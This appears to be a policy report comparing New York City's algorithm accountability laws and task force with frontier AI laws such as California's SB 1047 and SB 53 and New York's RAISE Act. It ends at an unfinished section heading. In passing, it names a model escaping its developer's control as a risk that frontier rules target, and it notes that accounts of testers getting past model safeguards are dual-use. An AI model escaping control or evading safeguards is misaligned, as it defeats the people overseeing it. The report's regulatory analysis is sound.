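# Why City Algorithm Accountability Laws Stalled, and What Frontier AI Oversight Can Learn

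## City algorithm rules and frontier AI rules: what each regulates

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about people or helps an official or employer make one. City governments run dozens of them. In New York, they affect where children go to school, which buildings the fire department inspects and how closely the child-welfare agency looks at a family. New York began trying to make these systems visible to outsiders in 2017, and other cities followed. More recently, California, New York State and the European Union have written rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

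For either city algorithm rules or frontier AI rules to work, an outsider has to find out what an organisation is doing with complicated software and be able to make it change course when something is wrong. The cities started years earlier, and their record has disappointed many observers. In *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI*, an article on the city's newest attempt, City & State wrote that the results in New York fell "far short of a coherent or enforceable framework". Whether "stalled" is the right word for the cities' record, and how much of that record carries over to frontier AI, depends on which part of the oversight process failed.

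### Three systems in one city

New York's education department uses a matching algorithm to place children in public high schools. Families rank the programmes they want, and each programme ranks its applicants by its admission rules, with random numbers to break ties. The software sends every child's application to the family's first choice. Each programme provisionally keeps its highest-ranked applicants, up to the number of seats, and rejects the rest. Rejected children go to their next choice, where they may displace applicants it had provisionally kept. The rounds continue until no rejected child has a choice left to try. The software applies rules that officials chose rather than making predictions, and parents who object usually object to those rules.

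The fire department's software does predict fire risk. It scores buildings using records of their characteristics and history. Inspectors cannot visit every building every year, so the department sends them to the buildings with the highest scores first. Scoring errors can subject landlords to unnecessary inspections or leave tenants in dangerous buildings that nobody inspects.

The most contested of the three tools belongs to the Administration for Children's Services, the city's child-welfare agency, and estimates which children face a higher risk of violence. City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) reports that the variables include neighbourhood and family size, which correlate with socioeconomic status, and that the score helps staff decide which cases to review. The score does not remove a child from a home, but a family could draw extra scrutiny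 partly because of where it lives, and never learn that software played a part.

By the mid-2010s, worries of this kind had reached legislators. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an analysis of a risk score that courts in Broward County, Florida, consulted about defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the score had rated black defendants as higher-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The software's maker disputed the analysis, and researchers still disagree about which measure of fairness such a score should meet. But the case gave a concrete example of how a private company's formula could treat groups differently while the people it affected had no way to examine it.

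In *Local Law 49 of 2018*, passed in December 2017, the New York City Council asked for advice on how a person could get an explanation of a decision, how the city could tell whether a system disproportionately affected particular groups, what to do for people a system had harmed, and what the public should be able to see.

### Transparency, accountability and the steps between them

Transparency means making information about a system available to someone outside the body that runs it. Accountability also requires that body to explain its conduct to an overseer, such as an office, regulator, legislature or auditor, that can judge it and impose consequences. A city can publish a complete inventory of its software without having to answer to anyone for any item on it. An inspector with access to confidential files and the power to order changes can hold an agency to account even if the public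 learns very little.

Several steps lie between publishing a fact and changing what an organisation does:

- **Duty:** a law or agreement obliges someone to act.
- **Scope:** a definition settles which systems or companies the duty covers.
- **Report:** the agency or company discloses what it has and what it does.
- **Access:** an outsider can inspect or test enough to check the report.
- **Assessment:** someone judges the system against a standard.
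- **Authority:** an overseer can order a change.
- **Consequence:** ignoring the duty or the order costs something.

The later sections cover these steps in order. For each step, they describe separately what lawmakers promised, what agencies or companies did, and what changed as a result.

New York City Council's *Local Law 35 of 2022* requires each city agency to report every year on each algorithmic tool it used at least once in the previous calendar year. The agency must give the tool's name and a short description, its purpose, the type and source of its data, how staff use the output, any vendor's part in it, and the month in which use began, if known. For the child-welfare tool, this gives residents a name, a purpose and a list of data types. The law gives no outsider a right to test the tool, sets no standard for the tool to meet, and includes no penalty for leaving it off the list.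 The Council wrote a transparency law, and it would be unfair to fault the law for not doing more, but the list alone does not make the city accountable for its algorithms.

### The measures and their status

This report refers throughout to four New York City measures. Local Law 49 of 2018 set up a task force to recommend how the city should handle automated decision systems. Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using an automated tool to screen job candidates or employees seeking promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Local Law 35 of 2022 created the annual inventory of algorithmic tools that city agencies use. The GUARD (Guaranteeing Unbiased AI Regulation and Disclosure) Act of 2025, a package of three bills, creates an Office of Algorithmic Accountability that must set standards for agencies' use of AI and publish a list of the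 systems it has assessed.

California's SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and limit severe risks from their models, and requires all frontier developers to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York State's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish their safety protocols, with oversight from a new office in the state's financial regulator. The EU AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose models to document them, and requires providers of the most capable ones to assess and reduce severe risks as well. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. *AISN #83*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, explains that "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

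| Measure | Who must act | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Local Law 49 (2018) | The mayor and a task force | Spent: the task force reported in November 2019 |
| Local Law 144 (2021) | Employers and employment agencies | In force since January 2023; enforcement since July 2023 |
| Local Law 35 (2022) | City agencies | In force; the latest report covers 2025 |
| GUARD Act (2025) | City agencies and a new office | Enacted; the office missed its June 2026 deadline |
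| SB 53 (2025) | Frontier developers | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (2025) | Large frontier developers | Not yet in force; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose rules | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | In force since August 2025; the European Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| White House Accord (2026) | Six signatory companies | Signed on 29 September 2026; no legal force |

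A law can be in force and still have little effect. The New York City Council passed the bill to create the GUARD Act's office by 48 votes to none on 25 November 2025, according to *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024) on intro.nyc, a site that tracks city legislation. The Act's three bills became Local Laws 188, 193 and 195 (intro.nyc, *Local Laws of 2025*, 2025), and the Council presented the package as one of the country's first comprehensive municipal frameworks for AI. Yet in July 2026, a month after the office was due, City & State found no sign that it existed, although the city had budgeted $1.4 million for six employees. The city has cut a similar post before. Mayor Bill de Blasio created an algorithms management and policy officer on the task force's advice, but the administration of his successor, Eric Adams, eliminated the position in 2022 and moved its duties to a new technology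 office.

The city's broader AI policy has also moved slowly. In August 2026, the state comptroller, who audits local governments, found that the city had only partially carried out recommendations from 2023 on how government should use AI, according to McDonough (2026), in *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*. The hiring law's problem has been enforcement, which began on 5 July 2023 (law firm Perkins Coie, *New York City Adopts Final Rules*, 2023). By April 2026 the city was rebuilding enforcement after a critical state audit, according to *New York AI laws, the working playbook for April 2026* (Braidwood, 2026), a guide from a company that sells compliance services.

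The frontier measures are too new to have a comparable record. According to Braidwood, the governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, and an amendment settled its final text on 27 March 2026. Developers will have had nine months to prepare for that text when it takes effect.

The Accord is voluntary. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that the audits are to be independent. A company that abandons these commitments breaks a promise to the president but does not violate a statute. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized part of the agreement as "police yourselves".

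### What limits the comparison

Oversight is easier for a city in one respect, because a city mostly oversees its own agencies. Local Law 49 covered only agencies whose heads the mayor appoints, and the mayor can order those heads to disclose what software their agencies run. A state that regulates a private company needs a legal basis for each demand, and the company can contest the demand in court.

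Independent oversight is harder for a city regulating its own agencies than for a state regulating frontier AI companies. Under Local Law 35, agencies report to an office that the mayor designates, and that office passes the results to the mayor and the Council's speaker. A tool that proves embarrassing is therefore likely to embarrass the mayor. Fining an agency would also have little effect, because the fine would move public money from one account to another. A state regulator has less reason to protect an AI company, and a fine on the company costs its shareholders money.

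Local Law 144 is an exception to this contrast because it regulates private employers. That makes it the closest city parallel to the frontier laws, and its history probably deserves more weight than the inventory's in judging how companies respond to a disclosure rule.

The number of parties to regulate also differs. New York's agencies reported 86 tools at 19 agencies for 2025, up from 31 tools at 11 agencies for 2022, according to Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026). The rise could reflect more software, fuller reporting or both. If the six budgeted employees of the new office divided the 86 tools evenly, each would follow about 14, spread across agencies that do different work. Frontier AI has few developers, so the regulated parties are easier to find. Hiscott and Hendrycks list the Accord's signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. That list leaves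 out developers abroad, but a regulator could still assign a team to each major company and get to know it well.

A general-purpose model is harder to examine than a fire-risk score, whose purpose an agency can state in a line. The model has no single purpose, and its developer cannot foresee everything that customers will do with it. City & State noted that in the city's 2025 inventory, at least one agency and four mayoral offices listed ChatGPT for tasks ranging from drafting emails to brainstorming interview questions. An overseer can check each of those uses and still know little about the underlying model.

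The kind of harm may matter most. City systems affect identifiable people, such as a child who misses a school place or a candidate whom a hiring tool screens out. These people can complain if they learn that software was involved. Local Law 144 requires employers to tell candidates, and it doesn't limit their right to sue. Cases also accumulate quickly enough to count. If a hiring tool passes 500 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women, an auditor can see the gap after one round of recruitment and check a year later whether it has closed.

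Frontier rules aim mainly at rare, severe events, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) uses a definition of risk from the US standards agency NIST that fits both city and frontier rules. It defines risk as the probability of an event combined with the size of its consequences. An unlikely event can therefore matter a great deal, but an overseer learns almost nothing from watching for it. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening in any year, the chance of ten years without one is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90%. If regulation halved the annual risk, that chance would rise to about 95%. Ten years without a disaster would be likely either way, so it could not show whether the regulation had worked. Frontier overseers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as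 tests of what a model can do, near misses and the quality of a company's procedures. This makes their task much harder than a city's. They also cannot wait for harm to appear before acting, although that is a tolerable way to correct a school-matching rule.

Some of that indirect evidence is itself dangerous to publish. Under Local Law 35, city agencies may withhold information if disclosure would endanger public safety or interfere with an active investigation. The conflict between disclosure and safety is more serious with frontier models. A regulator can learn what needs repair from a detailed account of how testers got past a model's safeguards, but an attacker can learn what to try from the same account. SB 53 therefore lets developers redact published documents to protect public safety and security. It also allows redactions to protect trade secrets, and either ground gives a company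 a respectable reason to withhold embarrassing information. Public transparency is harder here than in the cities. Accountability suffers less, because it requires only that a competent overseer see the unredacted version, though the public then has to trust that overseer's judgement on evidence it cannot see.

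## How a duty to publish became an advisory task force

On 24 August 2017 James Vacca, a Bronx council member who chaired the City Council's technology committee, introduced Int. 1696, New York's first draft of a legal duty to make algorithms accountable. The bill was demanding, though only about a hundred words long. Vacca came to the subject through policing, when his local precinct could not explain the formula behind its staffing, as Powles reported in *New York City’s Bold, Flawed Attempt to Make Algorithms Accountable* (2017).

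The bill covered agencies that used algorithms to target services, impose penalties or police people. Privacy Research Group's *New York City Council Hearing on Algorithmic Transparency Bill* (2017) quotes the bill's two requirements. Agencies would have had to publish their source code, and to run data that members of the public submitted and return the results. For example, a landlord could have read the code that scored a building for fire risk, then submitted a different building age to see how the score changed.

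By December both duties had gone, along with a milder one that replaced them for a few weeks in the autumn.

### Objections to the code and objections to a list

The technology committee heard the bill on 16 October 2017. Vacca called it the best-attended hearing in the committee's recent history, according to the journalism review CJR. Two officials spoke for the administration, one from the city's information technology department and one from the mayor's data analytics office. Most of the public witnesses supported the bill, according to *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019). The AI Now Institute, a research group at New York University, worked with a coalition of advocates to publish this "shadow report" on the city's whole effort.

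Supporters had good reason to want the code itself. The NYCLU, the state affiliate of the American Civil Liberties Union, told the committee that programmers in Colorado had written more than 900 mistakes into the software that ran the state's public benefits. The mistakes, which no summary of the system's purpose would have exposed, wrongly cost cancer patients and pregnant women their health coverage.

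The administration first objected in testimony that the bill reached the inner workings of all city software and would be too hard to carry out, according to Sunlight Foundation's *New York City commits to open data and open code* (2017). Notes by an audience member, abehmiel, who warned that they might contain errors, record a more specific complaint that IT departments would have to write a new body of software (*Algorithmic transparency legislation hearing 10/16/17*). This is a serious argument against the testing duty, because a program that reads from an agency's internal databases has no public interface, and someone would have to build and maintain one for every system. According to the same notes, a Cornell Tech researcher who liked the bill added that testing a system from the outside usually takes thousands of queries, so the public might have learned the least from the most expensive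 duty.

The feasibility objection is weak against a plain list of systems. An official has to write only a few lines about each system, which agencies now do every year under Local Law 35. The objection about breadth still applies, because a list of all algorithms could include every spreadsheet in city government, but a narrower definition would fix that while keeping the list.

The security objection was that published code would show attackers how the city's systems worked. Technologists at the hearing answered that open code is safer because more people find and repair its flaws. That is probably true of widely used software, but less so of an old agency program that few outsiders would bother to fix. ProPublica's *New York City Moves to Create Accountability for Algorithms* reported that the mayor's representatives also raised concerns about residents' privacy. Neither concern is a strong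 reason against publishing a list that gives each system's name, its purpose and the types of data it uses. A few police tools might work less well if suspects knew they existed, but an exemption could cover those.

Officials also feared that people would game the systems. The testing duty was the main problem here, because someone planning a false benefits claim could submit different versions until one passed the fraud check. The danger depends on whether people can misstate the inputs. A claimant can lie about income, for example, but a landlord can't easily lie about a building's age when the city has it on record. Knowing only that the city runs a fraud check would help a cheat very little.

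Tech:NYC, which represents technology companies in the city, called the bill "unworkable" because it could force publication of confidential and proprietary information. After the hearing, Freddi Goldstein, a spokeswoman for Mayor Bill de Blasio, told Powles that publishing a contractor's proprietary information would break the city's agreements and drive other companies away. This was a real obstacle for code licensed under existing contracts, but less of one for future contracts. The law professor Frank Pasquale told Powles that the city could demand openness in those from the start.

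The trade-secret objection barely applies to a list of the systems a city uses, because a company can hardly claim that a police department's purchase of its product is a secret in the way its formula is. According to research cited in *Remedying Public-Sector Algorithmic Harms* (Bunnell, 2021), state open-records laws almost always require governments to disclose their contracts with vendors.

City officials also made the good point that code is a small part of a decision, because algorithms mostly supplement the judgement of staff. The code behind a fire-risk score does not show whether inspectors follow it. But that is a reason to ask agencies to describe how they use each system. In *Testimony for Intro 1696-2017 (Open Algorithms Bill)*, Noel Hidalgo (2017), who runs the civic technology group BetaNYC, asked for something close to that. Hidalgo still wanted the code, but also a central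 listing of each algorithm's title and purpose, a named contact and an annual report. The Council therefore had before it a reporting duty that avoided nearly all of the administration's objections.

### The autumn draft and the December law

In October and November 2017 the Council negotiated over several drafts. Richardson describes one that would have required the mayor to publish a list of all automated decision systems that agencies used, with each system's purpose and the decisions it helped to make. The mayor would also have had to publish either a plan for releasing technical information about each system or a detailed statement of what prevented its release. This addressed the vendor problem by letting the city withhold information if it explained why. The draft would also have created a task force to recommend further rules.

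Powles reports that the administration rejected an intermediate draft, perhaps the same one, that would have compelled agencies to give the task force relevant information. Neither account explains why the administration refused a list, and neither do the objections made in October.

On 7 December the committee adopted a version with the task force and no disclosure duties, and on 11 December the Council passed it by 47 votes to none. Vacca, the bill's sponsor, told Powles that many of those involved "wanted to go a little slower". His own position was weak because term limits ended his time on the Council that month, and any longer negotiation would have gone on without him. New York City Council's *A Local Law in relation to automated decision systems used by agencies* (2017), the official file, shows that the bill became law on 11 January 2018 without de Blasio's signature, as the city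 charter allows.

Local Law 49 gave the task force 18 months to make recommendations on six subjects:

1. criteria for deciding which agency systems its proposed procedures should cover;
2. a procedure for people to request and receive an explanation of a decision that a system made or assisted;
3. a procedure for finding out whether a system disproportionately affects people by age, race, gender, disability or another listed characteristic;
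4. a procedure for dealing with cases in which such a system harms someone;
5. a process for publishing enough about each system for the public to "meaningfully assess" how it works and how the city uses it;
6. the feasibility of archiving systems and their data.

A later paragraph of the law greatly weakened this list by freeing the city from any duty to follow the recommendations. It also said that nothing in the law required disclosure that would break other laws, interfere with police work, endanger public health or safety, or reveal proprietary information. Another paragraph allowed the mayor or the chair to keep members out of meetings that might involve such material. The law also gave the task force no power to demand anything from an agency.

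Powles saw the difficulty before the task force existed, and predicted that a body without legal powers would find its job "Herculean, or perhaps Sisyphean". Bunnell, writing afterwards, called the flaws in execution both predictable and insurmountable. "Insurmountable" seems too strong, because the law did not forbid the city from showing the task force a list, and the mayor, who appointed the task force, could have ordered the agencies to cooperate with it. The law was defective because it left the matter to his goodwill, but it did not make the job impossible.

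### Eighteen months of meetings

The law gave the mayor until 11 May 2018 to convene the task force, and de Blasio announced it on 16 May. It had three co-chairs and 17 members by the time it reported, all volunteers. The co-chairs and six of the members worked for the city. The other 11 members came from universities, advocacy groups and industry, and included the head of Tech:NYC, which had opposed the original bill. These outsiders held a majority of the 20 seats, but the task force worked by consensus, so city officials could block anything they disliked.

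The task force moved slowly, according to Richardson's chronology. Its members first met in the summer of 2018 and spent most of the autumn and winter defining an automated decision system. A website appeared in November with a page about the task force and a contact form, but it did not name all the members until February 2019. On 1 March a coalition of advocates and researchers wrote to complain about the lack of progress and public involvement. Later that month the city comptroller asked for information on eight types of system, and the next day the task force announced its first public forums.

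The Council's technology committee called in the co-chairs on 4 April 2019, nearly 11 months after the mayor's announcement. They acknowledged that the task force had not agreed on a definition or examined any system the city used, and said the city did not plan to produce a list. Public forums followed on 30 April and 30 May, and smaller community sessions ran into September. By the end, the task force had collected more than 400 recommendations from members, experts and the public. It had also devised a legal review that let it look at four systems, one each from the transportation, police, education and fire departments. De Blasio released the task force's report on 19 November 2019.

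The central proposal was a new office, which the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) called an "Organizational Structure". The office would write guidelines telling agencies which systems to prioritize, based on factors such as the use of personal information and the size and duration of a system's effects on people. Agencies would report to the office on their highest-priority systems and publish what the law permitted. Residents would get a single online portal for questions about particular decisions, and the office would design a way to check systems for disproportionate impact. The task force members could not agree on whether the office should have enforcement powers, so they left those out.

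They acknowledged that reaching consensus had in some cases meant choosing a general recommendation over a specific one. As a result, many of the disclosure proposals include qualifiers such as "when possible" and "where legally permissible."

An appendix to the task force's report matches recommendations to all six subjects in Local Law 49, but Bunnell counts an answer only to the first. Both counts are defensible, because the task force mostly recommended that others do the design work, but Bunnell's is closer to what a resident with a complaint would have found. For instance, the law called for recommendations on a procedure by which a person could obtain an explanation. The task force recommended that the new office write guidelines on how agencies should respond to inquiries, which addresses the subject but gives no one a procedure to use. The appendix also cites two recommendations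 on archiving, while another chapter lists archiving among the subjects left unresolved.

### The chairs and their critics

The co-chairs wrote that they "couldn't be more proud" of the members. They explained that they had no model to follow and that such a complicated, new issue deserved long deliberation. The report attributes the difficulties to the broad legal definition, the members' different kinds of expertise, the logistics of coordinating 20 volunteers, and privacy and security laws.

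The shadow report by Richardson and others, which was written in anticipation of the official report and did not formally review it, describes much the same events but explains them differently. It says the city withheld what the task force needed and limited public involvement. The chairs shortened the public's part of the April forum by 30 minutes. The task force's website never carried details of the community sessions, although the official report presents public engagement as a strength of the process.

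The shadow report is not a neutral source, since Richardson had testified for the original bill and Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now, sat on the task force. But the evidence supports the critics on the main point. One week after the April hearing, AI Now published its own chart of known systems in New York, compiled from press reports and public documents. The chart was surely incomplete, but it showed that naming systems did not require a settled definition or access to secret code. The task force eventually examined four systems, which suggests that legal review delayed examination but did not prevent it.

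Some participants were harsher. Albert Fox Cahn, who had attended for a Muslim civil rights group, wrote a Fast Company opinion article titled *The first effort to regulate AI was a spectacular failure*. A city spokesman replied that Cahn had come to three of several dozen meetings and had misrepresented the process, according to Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn*. His attendance is a fair reason to discount his account of the meetings, but not the complaint that the task force lacked basic information, which the co-chairs had confirmed to the Council.

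Others were more positive. Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University computer scientist and task force member, said in the city's press release that overseeing such systems was difficult and that she looked forward to evidence of a strong commitment to public education. MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps for AI regulation* reported that another city spokesperson claimed an "overwhelming consensus on key, actionable recommendations". Despite the criticism, Bunnell called parts of the report a plausible roadmap.

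On 26 November 2019, a week after the task force reported, Council Member Peter Koo revived the idea of a list with a bill requiring agencies to report every year on the systems they used. The Council's inventory law, Local Law 35, dates from 2022, more than four years after the autumn 2017 draft proposed a duty much like it.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature began with much heavier duties in SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms," such as mass deaths from a weapon that a model helped to build, or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. It covered models that used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

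The version that reached the governor required developers to write a safety protocol, publish a redacted copy, and be able to shut a model down completely. It barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, they had to hire an outside auditor every year. They also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours to the state's attorney general, who could sue over violations.

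Wiener had already narrowed the bill in August 2024 by accepting amendments, several of them requested by the AI company Anthropic. The amendments removed a planned state regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and the threat of perjury charges for false statements to the state. They also restricted the attorney general's power to seek civil penalties before a model had caused harm. OpenAI still opposed the bill and argued that the federal government should set such rules.

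Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, without considering whether they were used in risky settings. He wrote that smaller models might prove just as dangerous and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security. He agreed that safety protocols were needed and that companies that broke the rules should face consequences.

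Newsom then asked experts for advice, as New York had done. A working group led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes delivered its final report in June 2025, recommending greater transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside verification of companies' claims. Wiener already had a narrower bill before the legislature, SB 53, which covered whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July he added duties to publish safety protocols and report incidents, citing the group's work. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

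California's advisory panel led to a statute within months. It had easier access to evidence than New York's task force, which needed facts that only city agencies held. California's experts could work from published research, companies' public documents and the history of other industries, so nobody could stall them by withholding information. They also had a governor who had said he wanted a law and a legislator with a bill ready to amend.

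SB 53 kept the published protocol, now called a frontier AI framework, along with incident reports and whistleblower protection. It dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, the shutdown requirement and the annual audit. A July 2025 version would have restored audits starting in 2030, but the legislature removed them before the final vote.

The cuts do not match the reasons in the veto message very well. Newsom had objected to selecting models by size, but SB 53 still does so, using the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the smaller companies Newsom had worried about are regulated less than before. The lighter duties do answer his complaint that SB 1047 applied strict standards to harmless uses. Even so, the cuts mainly removed what the industry had fought. Something similar happened in New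 York, where objections to publishing code ended with a list being dropped, though they barely applied to it.

### The RAISE Act, as passed and as amended

New York State's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The Act came between California's two bills and was stronger than one and weaker than the other. It required large developers to write and publish a safety protocol and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Like SB 1047, it prohibited them from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

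Governor Kathy Hochul signed that text in December 2025, but only after legislative leaders had agreed to replace much of it. In New York, a governor can approve a bill on the understanding that the legislature will pass a "chapter amendment" early in the next session. The signed text remained law for about three months, until the amendment of March 2026 brought the Act close to SB 53. The amendment removed the deployment ban and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. It kept the 72-hour deadline, which is stricter than California's usual 15 days, and added the oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

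The table sets out what became of the main duties in each measure.

| Measure | Duty in an earlier text | In the final law |
|---|---|---|
| Int. 1696 | Publish source code | Dropped |
| Int. 1696 | Let the public test systems | Dropped |
| Int. 1696 | Publish a list of systems with descriptions (autumn draft) | Dropped; a similar duty returned in 2022 |
| Int. 1696 | Convene a task force (autumn draft) | Survived |
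| SB 1047 to SB 53 | Publish a safety protocol | Survived |
| SB 1047 to SB 53 | Report safety incidents | Survived; the usual deadline went from 72 hours to 15 days |
| SB 1047 to SB 53 | Protect whistleblowers | Survived |
| SB 1047 to SB 53 | Withhold models that pose an unreasonable risk | Dropped |
| SB 1047 to SB 53 | Be able to shut a model down | Dropped |
| SB 1047 to SB 53 | Hire an outside auditor every year | Dropped |
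| RAISE Act | Publish a safety protocol | Survived |
| RAISE Act | Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Survived |
| RAISE Act | Withhold models that pose an unreasonable risk | Dropped |

### Workable laws or empty ones

Defenders of the narrower texts can point out that the broader ones never took effect. The governor vetoed SB 1047 but later signed SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed before it passed. In New York City, the administration and the technology industry opposed the original Int. 1696, while its replacement passed without a dissenting vote. Sunlight Foundation reported that the NYCLU, which had backed the first version, praised the final one as the first law in the nation to recognise that algorithmic bias needs public scrutiny. There is also a case for studying these systems before legislating. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who criticised such systems in her book *Weapons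 of Math Destruction*, compared the task force to a probe that a starship sends into a wormhole.

This is not a convincing defence of Local Law 49. A probe has to return information, and the Council had removed the clause that would have made agencies supply it. Narrowing the law made it easy to pass but hard to carry out. Publishing every line of code was probably impractical in 2017, and Vacca was right to give it up. But the list was practical, and without it the task force spent much of its 18 months debating systems it could not see.

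SB 53 was a better compromise than New York City's law. California gave up control over which models a company may release but kept disclosure, which New York City had given up for a study. SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a company that breaks its own safety promise violates state law. Before 2026, a company could drop such a promise without legal consequences.

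Critics can fairly answer that each company still writes the commitments it is held to. The leading developers had published frameworks voluntarily before the law required them, so a developer might comply with SB 53 while changing very little, and one that commits to less has less to violate. SB 1047 would have set an external standard of unreasonable risk, even if courts had needed years to settle what that meant. Without that standard, a California regulator can ask whether a developer kept its commitments but has much less ground for calling them inadequate.

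## Deciding which systems a rule covers

The task force spent much of its 18 months arguing over the sentence in Local Law 49 that defined which systems the law covered, and that definition was far too broad. SB 53 instead uses a threshold of 10^26 training operations to identify the models it covers. The threshold is easier to apply, but the amount of computation used to train a model is only a rough guide to what it can do.

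### How a spreadsheet came to count

Local Law 49 defined automated decision systems as "computerized implementations of algorithms" that are "used to make or assist in making decisions". The definition included systems "derived from machine learning" or from other data processing or AI techniques.

Suppose a city worker types the number of free beds at each homeless shelter into a spreadsheet, adds them up by borough with a sum formula, and sends a family to the borough with the most. The formula is an algorithm, because it is a set of instructions for solving a problem, and running it in a spreadsheet program makes it a computerized implementation. The mention of machine learning does not rule it out, because "including" introduces examples, not conditions, and a sum is a kind of data processing anyway. The worker used the totals to choose a borough, so the formula assisted in making a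 decision.

An internet search passes the same test, because a search engine ranks pages with an algorithm and an inspector might search for complaints about a contractor before deciding whether to visit. The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force wrote in its report that the definition "arguably includes tools as general as internet searches or spreadsheets".

The law's second filter was that the recommendations had to deal with *agency* automated decision systems, meaning those an agency used for decisions about rules, policies or actions "that impact the public". This excludes a spreadsheet of office supplies, but the bed count is still covered because the law set no minimum for how much a tool had to affect anyone or contribute to the decision.

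The members spent many months looking for a better definition. In August 2018 a coalition of advocates and researchers sent them one, which the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2019), a privacy group, quotes as covering "any software, system, or process that aims to aid or replace human decision making". The word "aims" would have excluded the search engine, which nobody designed to help city inspectors, but a spreadsheet that an agency built to rank applicants would still have counted.

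Meredith Whittaker wrote that she and other members from outside government had repeatedly argued for a broad definition, according to MuckRock. In her view, whether the rule covered a tool should depend on what an agency used it for, regardless of the software it ran on.

Cahn, who attended the early meetings, recalled in Fast Company that city officials warned a broad definition would cover every calculator and Excel document, so that an employee would need approval from other agencies to build a pivot table. The officials preferred to cover only algorithms and advanced machine learning. The members also debated whether the term could extend to automation on paper, such as the police department's Patrol Guide, or to the entrance exam for the city's high schools.

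The legal text did cover Excel documents, so Cahn was unfair to call the warning about Excel a straw man. But he was right that some of the most powerful automation in government runs on Excel or simple scripts. MuckRock gives the example of a formula that weights the factors in a decision about someone's benefits. Such a formula can do more harm than a sophisticated model that predicts when the city's printers will need toner, so a definition that excludes simple tools leaves out some that matter.

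### The checklist of May 2019

By the second public forum, on 30 May 2019, the chairs had published a three-page form for agencies to fill in. The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force's *Checklist for Determining whether a Tool or System is an ADS/Agency ADS* breaks the legal definition into five yes-or-no questions:

1. Is the tool an algorithm?
2. Does a computer carry it out?
3. Does it make a decision or assist in making one?
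4. Does an agency use it for decisions about rules, policies or actions?
5. Do those decisions affect the public?

A single "no" takes the tool outside the law's definition of an agency system.

Most of the form follows the law closely, but two passages narrow the law's coverage. The fifth question requires a "material impact" on a person or a population, and tells agencies to consider, for example, whether the decision concerns a legal right or eligibility for a benefit. A note below it excludes programs that only perform calculations for administrative convenience, or that "simply organize information, such as spreadsheets".

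Whether a rule covers the bed-count formula can depend on who fills in the form. One official could exclude it because it only replaces adding by hand, while another could consider it material because it helps decide where a homeless family sleeps. The form includes no guidance on which interpretation is correct.

At the forum, Cahn asked whether the checklist was narrower than the law and whether all the members had agreed to it, according to the transcript, published as the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force's *Public Engagement Forum* (2019). Jeff Thamkittikasem, the chair, had said earlier that the whole task force had reviewed the checklist. He now said it was a way to start talking to agencies, which were unsure what qualified, and not necessarily the definition the final report would use. Someone else, evidently a member, asked whether only the chairs could answer,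 then said there had been no consensus.

Dan Hafetz, who represented the Department of Social Services, defended the effort to narrow the term. He had drafted legislation for the Council in an earlier job, and called the legal definition "overbroad to a degree that really doesn't make sense". He thought most of the evening's speakers had a much smaller set of technologies in mind than the law covered. He was probably right, since they had talked about things like predictive policing and risk assessments of families.

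### Ranking systems instead of defining them

The final report kept the legal definition and proposed ranking the systems it covers. A diagram shows a wide field of computerized systems, with a line around the automated decision systems that is dotted because it is uncertain where they begin. Inside the line are systems that need no special management, followed by systems of low, medium and high priority. Agencies would deal with the highest-priority systems first, then others as resources allowed.

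The report lists the factors that the proposed office should consider at a minimum when it writes the guidelines for ranking, including:

- the type of task, and whether the tool helps to make a decision or only explores data;
- the use of machine learning and of personal information;
- how complex the tool is and how easily someone could explain it;
- the costs and benefits of using it, including the cost of delay;
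- the size and duration of its possible effects on people, and any known risk of bias.

This is a sensible list, and ranking hundreds of tools is a better way to divide limited attention than a yes-or-no definition. But the report doesn't weight the factors, which can conflict, so two agencies could apply the list in good faith and reach different results. For example, the high-school matching algorithm looks like a low priority because it uses no machine learning and an official can explain its rules in a paragraph. But it looks like a high priority given the size and duration of its effects, since it affects where tens of thousands of children spend four years.

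Some members wanted a more specific framework, but the report says that developing one would take more time and that it might have to vary between agencies. The task force therefore left the question, which it had been working on since the summer of 2018, to a future office.

### Obstacle or excuse

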